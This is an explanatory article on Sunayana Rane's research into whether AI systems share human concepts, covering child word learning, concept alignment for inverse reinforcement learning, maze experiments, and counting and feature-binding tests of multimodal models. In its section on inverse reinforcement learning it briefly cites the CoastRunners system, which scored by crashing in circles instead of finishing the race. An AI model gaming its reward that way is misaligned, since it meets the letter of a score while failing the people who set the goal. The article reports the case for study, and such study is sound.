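# Sunayana Rane: career, research on human concepts in AI, and views on alignment and law

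## Rane's training, collaborators and path to AI alignment

Sunayana Rane is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies whether AI systems and people understand the world through the same concepts. Rane works in the Computational Cognitive Science Lab of Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science. In *Concept alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2023) argue that humans and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. Rane has also written two papers that apply American law to AI.

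Duke University's *Duke Researcher Advances New Approaches to Making AI Safer and More Accountable* describes AI alignment as designing systems whose goals, reasoning and behaviour reliably conform to human intentions and values, and credits Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* with popularising the name. Value alignment, one part of that work, means making an AI system's goals match what people value. Concept alignment means making the concepts an AI system uses to understand a situation match the ones people use.

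An AI system can share a person's goal without sharing the concepts that the goal depends on. For example, a hypothetical household robot could have exactly the goal its owner intended, to clear the rubbish from the kitchen, and still throw away a child's drawing because its concept of rubbish includes any loose sheet of paper. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally that what people value, and even what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they are using at the time.

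### Career and collaborators

Rane lists Princeton's Department of Computer Science as their affiliation on their papers. The Griffiths lab still listed Rane as a graduate student in October 2026, and Griffiths's *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2026 does not include Rane among the lab's former graduate students. No first-hand source documents Rane's education before Princeton, the year they arrived there, a thesis defence, any later post, or how they are connected to the University of Chicago Law School.

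*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) and the 2025 position paper *AI's Growing Due Process Problem* nonetheless list the law school as Rane's second affiliation, alongside Princeton. (A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new method or result.) Rane lists only Princeton on a 2024 study of whether image generators can count.

Rane worked on *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) as a Student Researcher at Google, according to a footnote in the paper. The paper presents a collection of photographs with long written descriptions, and Rane shares first authorship with Yasumasa Onoe. The counting study *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (Rane, Ku and colleagues) has four co-authors from Google, including Jason Baldridge, Been Kim and Ian Tenney. It has no such footnote for Rane, so it is not evidence that Rane worked at Google a second time.

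Griffiths, the most frequent co-author, had worked on alignment for years before Rane's first papers. His CV lists a 2015–2016 grant from the Future of Life Institute for "Value alignment and moral metareasoning", and a share in the grant that funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2016, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its lead. He also wrote *Algorithms to Live By* (2016) with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Two former postdoctoral researchers in the lab, Mark Ho (now at New York University) and Ilia Sucholutsky (now at Purdue), worked with Rane and Griffiths on the formal version of the argument about concepts.

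Some of Rane's other collaborations are further from computer science. The bibliographic index ML Anthology lists a 2024 paper on the limits of vision-language models with Declan Campbell, Jonathan Cohen, Taylor Webb and others, and a 2025 paper with Cyrus Kirkman, Erica Cartmill, Jacob Foster and others on what people who test language models can learn from research on animal minds. A second index, RankDBLP, adds a 2025 conference paper with Max Gupta, Thomas McCoy and Griffiths. In both indexes, Rane is the sole author of only the legal papers.

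### Predicting which words children learn first

The earliest paper in these lists, *Predicting Word Learning in Children from the Performance of Computer Vision Systems*, is about how toddlers learn words, with little on values and nothing on law. A child who hears the word "dog" has to connect it with both chihuahuas and Bernese mountain dogs, in scenes full of other things the word could mean. Psychologists already had two fair predictors of which words children learn early: how often adults say the word to children, and its concreteness, meaning how far adult raters judge that people can experience the thing through the senses. Neither directly measures how hard it is to connect a word with the look of the thing it names. Rane, Nencheva and colleagues proposed measuring that difficulty with computer vision systems, reasoning that if a system does badly on a word, the word may be hard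 to learn by looking.

The team included Mira Nencheva and Casey Lew-Williams from Princeton's psychology department, Zeyu Wang from electrical and computer engineering, and Olga Russakovsky from computer science. Russakovsky had led the 2015 paper on the ImageNet challenge, a standard test of image recognition, and this study used ImageNet pictures as training data. The study went online in July 2022. That October, its title was still *Correspondences between word learning in children and captioning models*, and its abstract covered only systems that write captions. The version presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 conference added simpler image classifiers and a comparison with word frequency.

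The researchers took their data on children from WordBank, a database in which parents of 5,520 toddlers learning North American English reported the words their child could say. It covers about 1,200 words that children commonly produce between 16 and 30 months. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which at least half the children produce it. The researchers averaged these ages within 20 categories, from body parts and animals to helping verbs and connecting words such as "because". They left out sound effects like "cockadoodledoo", which a system limited to pictures and text cannot learn.

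For the machines they used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each, of which 113,278 served for training and 5,000 for validation. They trained systems on two tasks:

- **Classification.** The system predicts which of 855 words apply to a picture. A word counts as applying if any of the five captions mentions it. The score for each word is roughly the chance that the system ranks a random picture with the word above a random picture without it.
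- **Captioning.** The system writes a sentence about the picture. An automatic scorer called SPICE breaks the sentence into small units, such as "woman-sitting", and checks each against the human captions. A word's score is the average over all the units that contain it.

The researchers reported six set-ups, three for each task. The classifiers used two standard image networks, VGG with pretraining on ImageNet and ResNet50 with and without it. VGG did not converge without pretraining, so they dropped that version. Each captioning system combined one of two sets of pretrained visual features with either an older LSTM language network or a newer Transformer.

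They then correlated each category's average machine score with the average age at which children learn its words, as shown in the table. A negative correlation means that children learn categories with higher machine scores earlier. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no relation, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The last two columns give the machine score's p-value when the statistical model also includes word frequency or concreteness, respectively.

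| Vision system | Correlation with age of acquisition | p | p with frequency added | p with concreteness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: VGG, pretrained | −0.28 | 0.232 | 0.306 | 0.884 |
| Classifier: ResNet50, from scratch | −0.14 | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.631 |
| Classifier: ResNet50, pretrained | −0.53 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.213 |
| Captioning: ResNet101 with LSTM | −0.52 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.574 |
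| Captioning: object-detector features with LSTM | −0.62 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.668 |
| Captioning: object-detector features with Transformer | −0.57 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.621 |

All three captioning systems and one classifier show the expected relation. Pretraining on ImageNet seems to matter a good deal, since the same ResNet50 network has a weak correlation without it and a respectable one with it. But it cannot be the only factor, because VGG was also pretrained on ImageNet and its correlation is not significant. Using an LSTM or a Transformer made little difference.

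The machine scores compared well with word frequency as predictors of age of acquisition. Frequency in speech to children correlated with age of acquisition at −0.38, just short of significance, and at −0.49 by rank correlation, which was significant. When the researchers put frequency and machine score into the same regression, scores from the four successful systems still predicted age of acquisition and frequency no longer did, though one of the four was exactly at the significance threshold of 0.050.

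Once concreteness ratings enter the regression, no machine score adds a detectable effect, and the estimated effect for the captioning systems changes sign. Concreteness and a machine score together account for 63 to 78 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition across the six set-ups, while frequency and a machine score account for 33 to 43 per cent in the four successful ones.

Rane and colleagues attributed this to the overlap between the captioning scores and concreteness, which correlate at between 0.69 and 0.74. A regression on some twenty categories has little chance of separating their effects. They consider the overlap a success because the captioning scores were meant to capture how easily a word attaches to something visible, and concreteness ratings are people's judgements of much the same thing. A vision system can also produce its scores from a dataset, without asking people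 to rate the words.

That defence is fair, but it narrows the claim. Correlations of about 0.7 mean that the captioning scores and the ratings share roughly half their variation, and whatever helps to predict children's learning seems to lie in the shared half. The study therefore provides an automatic but rather rough substitute for concreteness ratings. The researchers suggest that machines may also have picked up something about word learning that the ratings miss, but the study does not show this. For example, "hello" and "economy" get similar ratings for abstractness, yet "hello" tends to come with a wave and "economy" with nothing in particular. Testing the suggestion would take a word-by-word analysis, which they left for later.

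They had stronger evidence against the possibility that the systems' performance merely reflects how often each word occurs in their training data. Words for food and drink, and descriptive words, are much more frequent in speech to children than in COCO captions, yet the systems still predicted the ages at which children learn words in those categories. Quantifiers such as "more" are common in both sources but hard for both toddlers and the systems.

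The study has limitations that matter for Rane's later work. The researchers scored each system once, after training, so they did not follow the order in which a system acquires words. The data on children record what parents heard them say, and a child may understand a word well before saying it. Most importantly, the researchers did not examine how the systems work internally. They raise the possibility that children and models learn by mechanisms that are similar in some unknown way. Their more cautious explanation, which does not require similar mechanisms, is that both face the same problem and that this problem is harder for some words than for others.

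The researchers expected that training on recordings from cameras worn by children would strengthen the correlation, but they did not try it. Other groups had already trained networks on recordings from infants' head cameras, but mainly to study how children learn to recognise objects, not when they learn particular words.

### From behaviour to concepts

In a description of their research for the Griffiths lab, Rane asks whether alignment is needed at the representational or behavioural level to produce the behaviour people expect. Behavioural alignment would mean that a system does what a person would do, or succeeds and fails where a person would. Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems, such as a person and a model, agree. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test behaviour in every situation. A model that has matched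 people on every test so far, but represents the world differently, may behave differently from them in a situation the tests left out.

The word-learning study provided the first kind of evidence but not the second. It found that machines and toddlers have trouble with the same categories, but it did not show whether a captioning model's notion of a dog resembles a child's. The order of the papers suggests that this gap may have led Rane to the question about levels, though Rane does not say so. The toddler study went online in 2022, and the two papers on concept alignment followed in 2023. That year Rane was also one of many co-authors of a first version of *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, which Sucholutsky led and which came out in a journal in 2025.

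For the counting study, Rane and colleagues returned to WordBank for the 40 food and animal words that children learn most easily, then asked an image generator for pictures of one to fifteen of each. They borrowed the test from developmental psychology, where a child has to hand over a given number of toys. In the first legal paper, Rane observes that courts can settle contract disputes because judges can make reasonable inferences about what the parties believed and wanted. Until people can make such inferences about an AI system, Rane writes, they have not properly aligned it "at the word- and concept-level".

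In their 2023 work, Rane and colleagues hold that an agent must align its representation of a situation with that of humans to align its values with theirs, and they set out to show what goes wrong when the representations differ.

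## The argument that shared concepts must come before shared values

Rane and colleagues criticise inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an established method for getting a machine to learn what people value. An IRL system watches how someone acts and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how good that person considers it. The first argument for IRL is that people are bad at writing goals down. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score well by crashing round in circles.

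A machine could avoid the problem by copying people, but copying gives little guidance in situations that nobody has demonstrated, and it cannot produce better behavior than the people being copied. A reward function still applies in new situations. If a machine infers from someone's meals at home that they dislike spinach, it can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

To infer wants from actions, the observer has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best available action most of the time, with some random slips. Psychologists have known for decades that this is false, but it has been very useful. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, point out that it underlies expected utility theory, which in turn supports algorithms that scale to large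 problems and predict behaviour in new ones. Until recently, no theory of human error was general enough to replace it. Random slips also do limited damage because, unlike systematic errors, they tend to cancel out over many observations.

### Standing in the bike lane

Rane and colleagues are interested in a systematic error that arises when an observer and an actor understand a situation through different concepts. For example, someone waiting to cross a busy road might stand in the bike lane without noticing it. An observer who knows what a bike lane is, and assumes that everyone else does too, would conclude that a sensible person standing there must want a bicycle to hit them.

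This person is planning with a construal, a simplified picture of the task that may leave out real features of it. The idea comes from value-guided construal, a theory that Ho, Griffiths and others published in 2022. According to the theory, people save attention by leaving out details that would not improve their plan. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. A construal's score in the theory is how well the resulting plan works in the real world, minus a penalty for each thing the person has to keep in mind. People can also leave out things that matter, through habit or ignorance.

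The mathematics describes a task by its states s, its actions a, a reward function R, and a transition function T, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observer sees a trajectory ζ, the sequence of states and actions, and standard IRL applies Bayes's rule to it:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

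P(R) is how plausible a reward function was beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the probability of the observed actions if the person wanted R, which the observer calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions. Those probabilities assume that the person plans near-optimally and knows the true T, and this assumption causes the error in the bike-lane case. The true T includes cyclists, so standing in the lane is very improbable for anyone who dislikes collisions.

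Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a construed transition function, T̃, and have the observer infer it along with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The observer can now consider that the person may want to cross safely and has not noticed the lane. This explanation predicts the behaviour as well as a wish for a collision does, and it is far more plausible to begin with.

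### How large the error can be

For the cost of ignoring construals, Rane and colleagues turn to a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They compare two policies, one learned by an observer who allows for the construal and one by an observer who does not. The performance gap is the difference in expected discounted reward, V, when each policy operates in the real task:

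|V(with construal) − V(without)| ≤ γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value. The last factor is the mismatch between the true and construed dynamics. This is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over every possible next state, for the state and action where the two dynamics differ most. It is 0 if they agree everywhere and at most 2.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1. The highest possible return is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and the bound is the mismatch multiplied by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. If an action always works but a person thinks it works 99 per cent of the time, the mismatch is 0.02 and the gap is at most 1.8. If they think it works 90 per cent of the time, the mismatch is 0.2 and the bound is 18, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 10.

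With these numbers, the bound stops being useful at a mismatch of about 0.11. Most of the misunderstandings Rane and colleagues have in mind are much larger. If someone is certain that a wall blocks a move, but the move in fact always succeeds, the mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180.

Rane and colleagues take the bound to mean that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. But the bound is an upper limit, so it permits a large gap without showing that there is one. It shows instead that a small enough conceptual difference can do only limited harm. The set-ups also differ. The expert studied by Viano and colleagues operates under different dynamics, for example by driving a car with other technical characteristics, whereas the person in the bike lane is in the same world as the observer and misreads it. Rane and colleagues cite the theorem without reworking the proof for that case, and their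 maze simulations are better evidence.

### Alice and the unlocked buildings

Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She does not know that some of the buildings are unlocked and that she could cut through them, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the city concludes that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

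Rane and colleagues turned the story into grid mazes with a pink goal (the bakery) and a yellow one (the restaurant). Three-by-three blocks of squares represent buildings. Dark blue squares are impassable, but walkers can pass through the light blue ones, called notches. The researchers simulated four kinds of walker by combining two preferences (pink or yellow) with two construals (using the notches as shortcuts or treating every block as solid). Each kind walked through three grids, which gave twelve paths. One IRL model inferred only the reward from these paths, and the other inferred both the reward and the construal.

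The revealing case is the walker that prefers pink but does not understand notches. In one grid, an ordinary route leads to pink, and the walker takes it. In the other two, it could reach pink only through notches, so it settles for yellow.

A simplified version of the inference, which considers only destinations and allows no slips, shows why the models reach different conclusions. The joint model starts with four possible Alices. Her visit to the restaurant when the courtyard is closed rules out only the Alice who prefers the bakery and knows about the unlocked buildings. Her visit to the bakery in the grid where she can walk to it rules out both Alices who prefer the restaurant, leaving one possibility. The reward-only model starts with two Alices, both of whom know every shortcut, and neither fits all three trips. It therefore has to treat some trips as slips, and one mistaken visit to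 the bakery is more likely than two to the restaurant. As a result, it assigns a high probability to Alice preferring the restaurant, and more observations in closed courtyards would raise that probability further.

The joint model got this case right. When walkers understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people animated replays of the same paths. Participants answered two true-or-false questions about each walker, one on whether the walker realised they could pass through notches and one on whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. The table gives the results for the preference question.

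| Walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

All four results are far better than chance. People's inferences about preference correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint model (p = 0.029) and at 0.76 with those of the reward-only model (p = 0.242). Each correlation uses only four data points, one per walker, so the comparison depends heavily on the single hard case.

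The instructions also helped participants by explaining that notches are hard to see, that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who is not paying attention to the notches, and that everyone heads for their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. Participants therefore began with much the same assumptions as the joint model. The study shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know what the possible construals are, though 30 per cent still get the hard case wrong. It does not show whether they would think of the right construal unprompted, as an observer on a real street must.

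The maze example has only two goals and two construals. Rane and colleagues concede that a hard-coded model like theirs "would clearly be insufficient" in real settings, where there are countless features that a person might overlook. They say they wanted to demonstrate the problem rather than solve it, and the maze does demonstrate it. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how much harm it does.

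### How people and machines could come to share concepts

*Concept Alignment*, a poster Rane and colleagues presented at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that shared concepts must come before shared values. It has no model or experiment. Young children who watch someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will say that the tall glass has more. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Been Kim, a co-author of Rane's counting study, gives an example involving adults in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*. The Korean word "jeong" names a non-romantic feeling, somewhere between liking and love, that grows slowly. To explain why it matters to someone, Kim would first have to explain a lot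 of Korean culture.

AI systems can use a familiar word for an unfamiliar concept. One image classifier had learned to apply "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. Rane and colleagues connect such cases to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and each would fit anything the speaker does. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's fluent use of a word does not prove that the word stands for the same concept as it does for people.

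People nevertheless learn words and mostly understand one another. According to the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, children first learn words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning, mainly by analogy. Experience connects the words to things in the world. One person may picture a red apple and another a green one, but both have held and eaten apples, which is enough for them to talk about apples. Conversation then narrows the remaining differences, as speakers adopt each other's words and sentence structures and correct misunderstandings.

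Machines store what they learn as long lists of numbers, which are hard to match with concepts that people recognise. Rane and colleagues see a partial parallel to Carey's account in multimodal models. The image generator Imagen, for example, starts with a text model that holds rich information about words, and learns to connect visual information to it. The words come first and pictures add to their meaning, although here the placeholders already contain a lot of information at the start.

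They propose that developers tie a model's words to images, sound, touch and other senses, and check which concepts it has formed by using interpretability tools, which investigate why a model produces a given output. Research on people would set the standard. If psychologists found, say, that children recognise an apple by 18 months, know how it feels and tastes by three years, and use the word reliably by five, developers could test a model for each kind of knowledge. They also propose that models should adjust their concepts in conversation, as people do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rank highest, is interactive, but it works on behaviour, and they write that nobody knows whether it encourages human-like concepts.

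The programme's stated goal is communication with AI that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among humans, which is a standard of behaviour. If Quine's argument means that fluent conversation cannot prove shared concepts, then meeting this goal would not prove them either. Rane and colleagues say that machines should face a higher standard of proof than people because machines do not share human bodies or experience. That is a good reason to run more tests, including tests of a model's internals, but the researchers do not say which result would be enough.

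### Whether shared concepts are really a prerequisite

The maze supports a somewhat different claim from the one in the paper's title. The successful observer represents Alice's picture of the city alongside its own, which includes the notches she doesn't know about, rather than sharing her concepts. This is arguably better than sharing them, because a machine that did not represent notches either could never tell her that the building is unlocked. The model also infers concepts and values together from the same paths, rather than settling the concepts first.

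Inferring both at once raises a difficulty that Rane and colleagues do not discuss. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns what the person wants into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They prove that some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because one of the simplest is that the person wants nothing and the planner ignores rewards. Every sensible account of a person also has a reversed version of similar complexity, in which they want the opposite and are perversely bad at getting it. Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. The observer has to add assumptions that do not come from the behaviour.

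The joint model makes two such assumptions, that people plan well given their construal and that only two construals are possible. A psychological theory supports the first. The second is a feature of the maze, and relaxing it brings the ambiguity back, because each additional thing Alice might have misunderstood gives another way to explain away a trip that contradicts a supposed preference.

Banerjee, Ho and colleagues have since measured how hard it is to recover a construal in a richer setting. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mix of tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover those tendencies from 125 drives per driver. They were more successful with cones, which carried a small penalty for being hit, than with parked cars, which carried a penalty ten times as large. This is because drivers have such strong reasons to attend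 to parked cars that a bias against noticing them seldom shows. The researchers also applied the method to real road scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, again with simulated drivers. This is progress on scale, but they treat the reward as known and infer only the bias, while Rane's problem is to infer both.

Other researchers question whether the observer needs to recover the construal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions under which a wrong model of the person leads to wrong conclusions about the reward, which implies that some wrong models are harmless. Viano and colleagues built an algorithm that prepares for the worst mismatch within a set range without identifying the actual one, and it performed more stably than standard IRL. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of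 Human Values* (2025) instead faults IRL for not representing why people value things. People often value one outcome only because they believe it leads to another.

The most awkward objection comes from a paper that Rane co-wrote. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey how researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning measure representational alignment, translate between two systems' representations and bring them closer together. They list "concept(ual) alignment" as another name for their subject, and they write that representational alignment is "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs, nor will it guarantee them". Two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different steps, and a model could likewise do what people want using concepts very different from theirs. Griffiths is also an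 author of both papers.

The two positions are compatible if "value alignment" means more than good outputs so far. Similar concepts would then be a safeguard in situations the tests left out, a problem Muttenthaler and colleagues also raise. This claim is weaker and more defensible than the claim that value alignment is impossible without similar concepts, and it has some support. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, found that human-like representations help a system explore more safely and generalise better while it learns what people value. However, the benefit may not grow steadily as representations become more human-like. In earlier work that the survey describes, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models with representations very close to or very far from human ones learned well from a few examples, while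 those in between did worse. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) also cautions that a representational test may measure concepts with little bearing on the task.

Recent work is divided on whether shared concepts must come first. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes close to Rane's view, holding that value alignment rests on a shared representation of the situation. It grants that RLHF and similar methods work where such a representation is already tacitly in place, which may cover a good deal of everyday use. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which counts against a strict sequence. *Alignment Games* (2026) treats conceptual alignment similarly, as something collaborators work out during a task and only as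 far as the task requires. Rane and colleagues could accept much of this, since *Concept Alignment* also calls for continual adjustment through conversation, but doing so would reduce their claim that concept alignment is a "prerequisite" to little more than the claim that it is also necessary.

In one respect the order is reversed, because developers must make a decision about values before they can align any concepts. People differ in their concepts, as the example of jeong shows, so developers who want a model to share human concepts must decide whose. Muttenthaler and colleagues list that choice among the risks of representational alignment because it can introduce unintended bias.

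## Experiments on whether AI models have human concepts

Developers have to find out which concepts a model has before they can align those concepts with anyone's. Rane's experiments use tests that psychologists designed for children and animals, and AI models have often failed them. A model may fail because it lacks the concept. It may also have the concept, or be able to learn it easily, but fail because of how it was trained or tested. Rane has co-written papers that support each explanation.

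### Counting and sameness

Children can usually recite "one, two, three" well before they know what the words mean, so psychologists prefer to test their understanding by asking for a given number of toys, in the Give-N task. By about age three, most children can reliably give one toy but not two. A few months later they can give two, and then slowly three and sometimes four. After that they work out that adding one to any number gives the next, and they learn the larger numbers all at once.

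Rane and colleagues adapted the task for three versions of Parti, a Google image generator, with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some prompts were plain, such as "five lemons". Others added a common adjective ("fluffy dogs") or an odd one ("spiky dogs"), or named a medium such as graffiti or sculpture. Human raters counted the objects in each picture. The table gives the correlation between the number in the prompt and the number in the picture.

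| Prompt | 350 million | 3 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Common adjective | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Odd adjective | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Named medium | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Performance jumped between the smallest model and the middle one, then levelled off. The largest model was fairly reliable up to four and somewhat better than the others on five and six, but all three struggled from seven onwards. Rane and colleagues conclude that the models never make the step that lets children learn the larger numbers all at once, and compare the models' behaviour with that of children aged three to four.

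Correlation is a lenient measure because a model that tends to draw more objects for larger numbers will score well without counting. Drawing exactly nine apples may also be poor evidence that a model has a concept of nine. Accuracy rose again at "nine" for all three models, and the two larger ones often arranged the objects in a three-by-three grid, which Rane and colleagues suggest may be common in the training data.

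By the same reasoning, a model's failure to draw eight hairy oranges is weak evidence that it lacks the concept of eight, because "hairy" makes the task harder in a separate way. Context also affects how young children perform. In an earlier study, a 26-month-old gave one treat to each of the family's dogs but did not give one pea to each of a set of toy trains.

Rane, Campbell and Griffiths (2024), in *Investigating Same-Different Concept Understanding in Generative Multimodal Models*, tested image generators on the concept of "same" and "different", which researchers have studied in both people and animals. The generators showed some understanding of it, but this varied a good deal depending on whether the objects had to match in texture, colour, rotation or size. Someone with a general concept of sameness should be able to apply it to all four. However, a generator might have the concept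 of "same rotation" but be bad at drawing rotated objects.

### Keeping track of which feature belongs to which object

Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue circle. A list of its features (red, blue, square, circle) would also describe a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two pictures apart, a viewer has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this binding, and people do it by attending to one object at a time. If they have to answer too quickly, they may report a red square when the picture contains a green square and a red circle.

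Campbell, Rane and colleagues proposed in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) that many odd failures of multimodal models are binding failures. They asked GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. When the target had a colour of its own, the models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only its combination of colour and shape was unique, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell steeply as the researchers added more. The number of objects alone cannot explain this drop, because it made no difference when the target had its own colour.

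The models also counted well up to about five objects and badly from six, much as people do when they get only a glance. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects looked alike. The researchers attribute this to similar objects interfering with one another. The prompt told the models to describe each object before giving a total, so they could go through the objects one by one, at least in words.

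Another experiment directly varied the risk of confusion. A scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, makes it easy to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors when describing scenes that contained more of these triplets. Four image generators showed the same pattern in the pictures they produced.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that these errors are evidence that the models represent objects in a human-like way but keep track of them poorly. A system that stored "red square" as a single unit could not attach the red to the wrong shape, so a system that mixes up features must represent colour and shape separately, as people do. Separate representations help it apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things.

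The researchers inferred this from behaviour because they could not inspect the proprietary models. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) later examined the internals of multimodal models. They found a mechanism that uses an object's location to bind its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of that mechanism.

Problems with binding can also make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. In 200 visual analogy problems, the models had to choose which of two pairs of shapes had the same relations as a given pair, such as "same shape, different colour". GPT-4v was right 91 per cent of the time when all three pairs were in one image and 99 per cent when each had its own image. GPT-4o and Claude were almost perfect either way.

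Gemini is the exception. It scored 56 per cent with one image and 60 per cent with separate images, a difference within the margin of error. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Yet in both formats it made no mistakes when asked to list all the objects' features. This looks like a failure to reason about relations rather than a binding problem.

### When training is the obstacle

A long dispute about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) is the clearest example of how training can hide what a model is able to learn. A CNN processes a picture by sliding small filters across it to detect features such as edges. In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre tested CNNs on pairs of irregular outlines that were either identical or different. Ricci told Nautilus that the same-different relation is a good test because it doesn't depend on what the shapes look like.

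The CNNs had difficulty, and in 2022 Puebla and Bowers found that even much larger ones succeeded only on shapes similar to those in their training data. Some researchers tentatively concluded that the architecture was unsuited to learning abstract relations. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) points out that three-month-old infants and honeybees, by contrast, can learn the same-different relation.

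Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, kept the architecture and the training data and changed only the training method. They used ten versions of the task, each with a different type of shape. Conventional training looks for one set of weights, φ, that minimises the total error, where L_t is the error on task t:

Σ L_t(φ)

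CNNs with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly performed at the level of guessing after this training, even on the types of shape they had trained on. The researchers then used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights, θ, from which a little practice on any of the tasks gives good results:

Σ L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

The gradient, ∇L_t(θ), shows how to change the weights to increase the error fastest, so each step of practice subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small number, α. In each round, a copy of the network practises on four to ten labelled pictures with one type of shape and then classifies three new ones. The algorithm adjusts the starting weights to reduce the errors on the new pictures. Remembering the angles of particular shapes helps little with the new pictures, but noticing whether two shapes match always helps.

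The six-layer network became almost perfect on the types of shape it was trained on. When the researchers left one type out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was around 95 per cent or higher for all but three types. On the hardest type, made of straight lines, the network still did better than chance, while the much larger networks of Puebla and Bowers had done no better than chance.

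Failure under one training method therefore does not show that an architecture cannot learn a concept. But the result doesn't show that CNNs ordinarily learn this concept, because the researchers chose a method that rewards generalising. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the meta-trained network is trained on a few labelled examples before it is tested and the conventional one is not.

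### When the test is the obstacle

DOCCI, the collection of photographs and descriptions that Rane worked on at Google, shows how a test can misjudge a model. Jason Baldridge, one of the researchers, and his family took all 14,847 photographs. They set up many of the photographs to test known weaknesses of image generators, such as counting and spatial relations, and included groups of near-identical scenes, such as different numbers of green apples on a table.

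Annotators made short notes on each object, combined them into a draft, then added details such as textures and positions. The descriptions average 136 words, compared with 11 in COCO, the caption collection used in the word-learning study. In a test by Onoe and colleagues, people shown a description and five similar photographs picked the right photograph 97.1 per cent of the time.

Researchers can use the collection to train and test models that describe pictures, or use the descriptions as prompts for image generators. The team gave the descriptions to Imagen, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, which all made mistakes in counting, spatial relations and written text. But Stable Diffusion XL can take in only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Imagen 128, so neither received all of a typical description. If their pictures lack a detail from the end of a description, the omission isn't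 evidence about the model's concepts.

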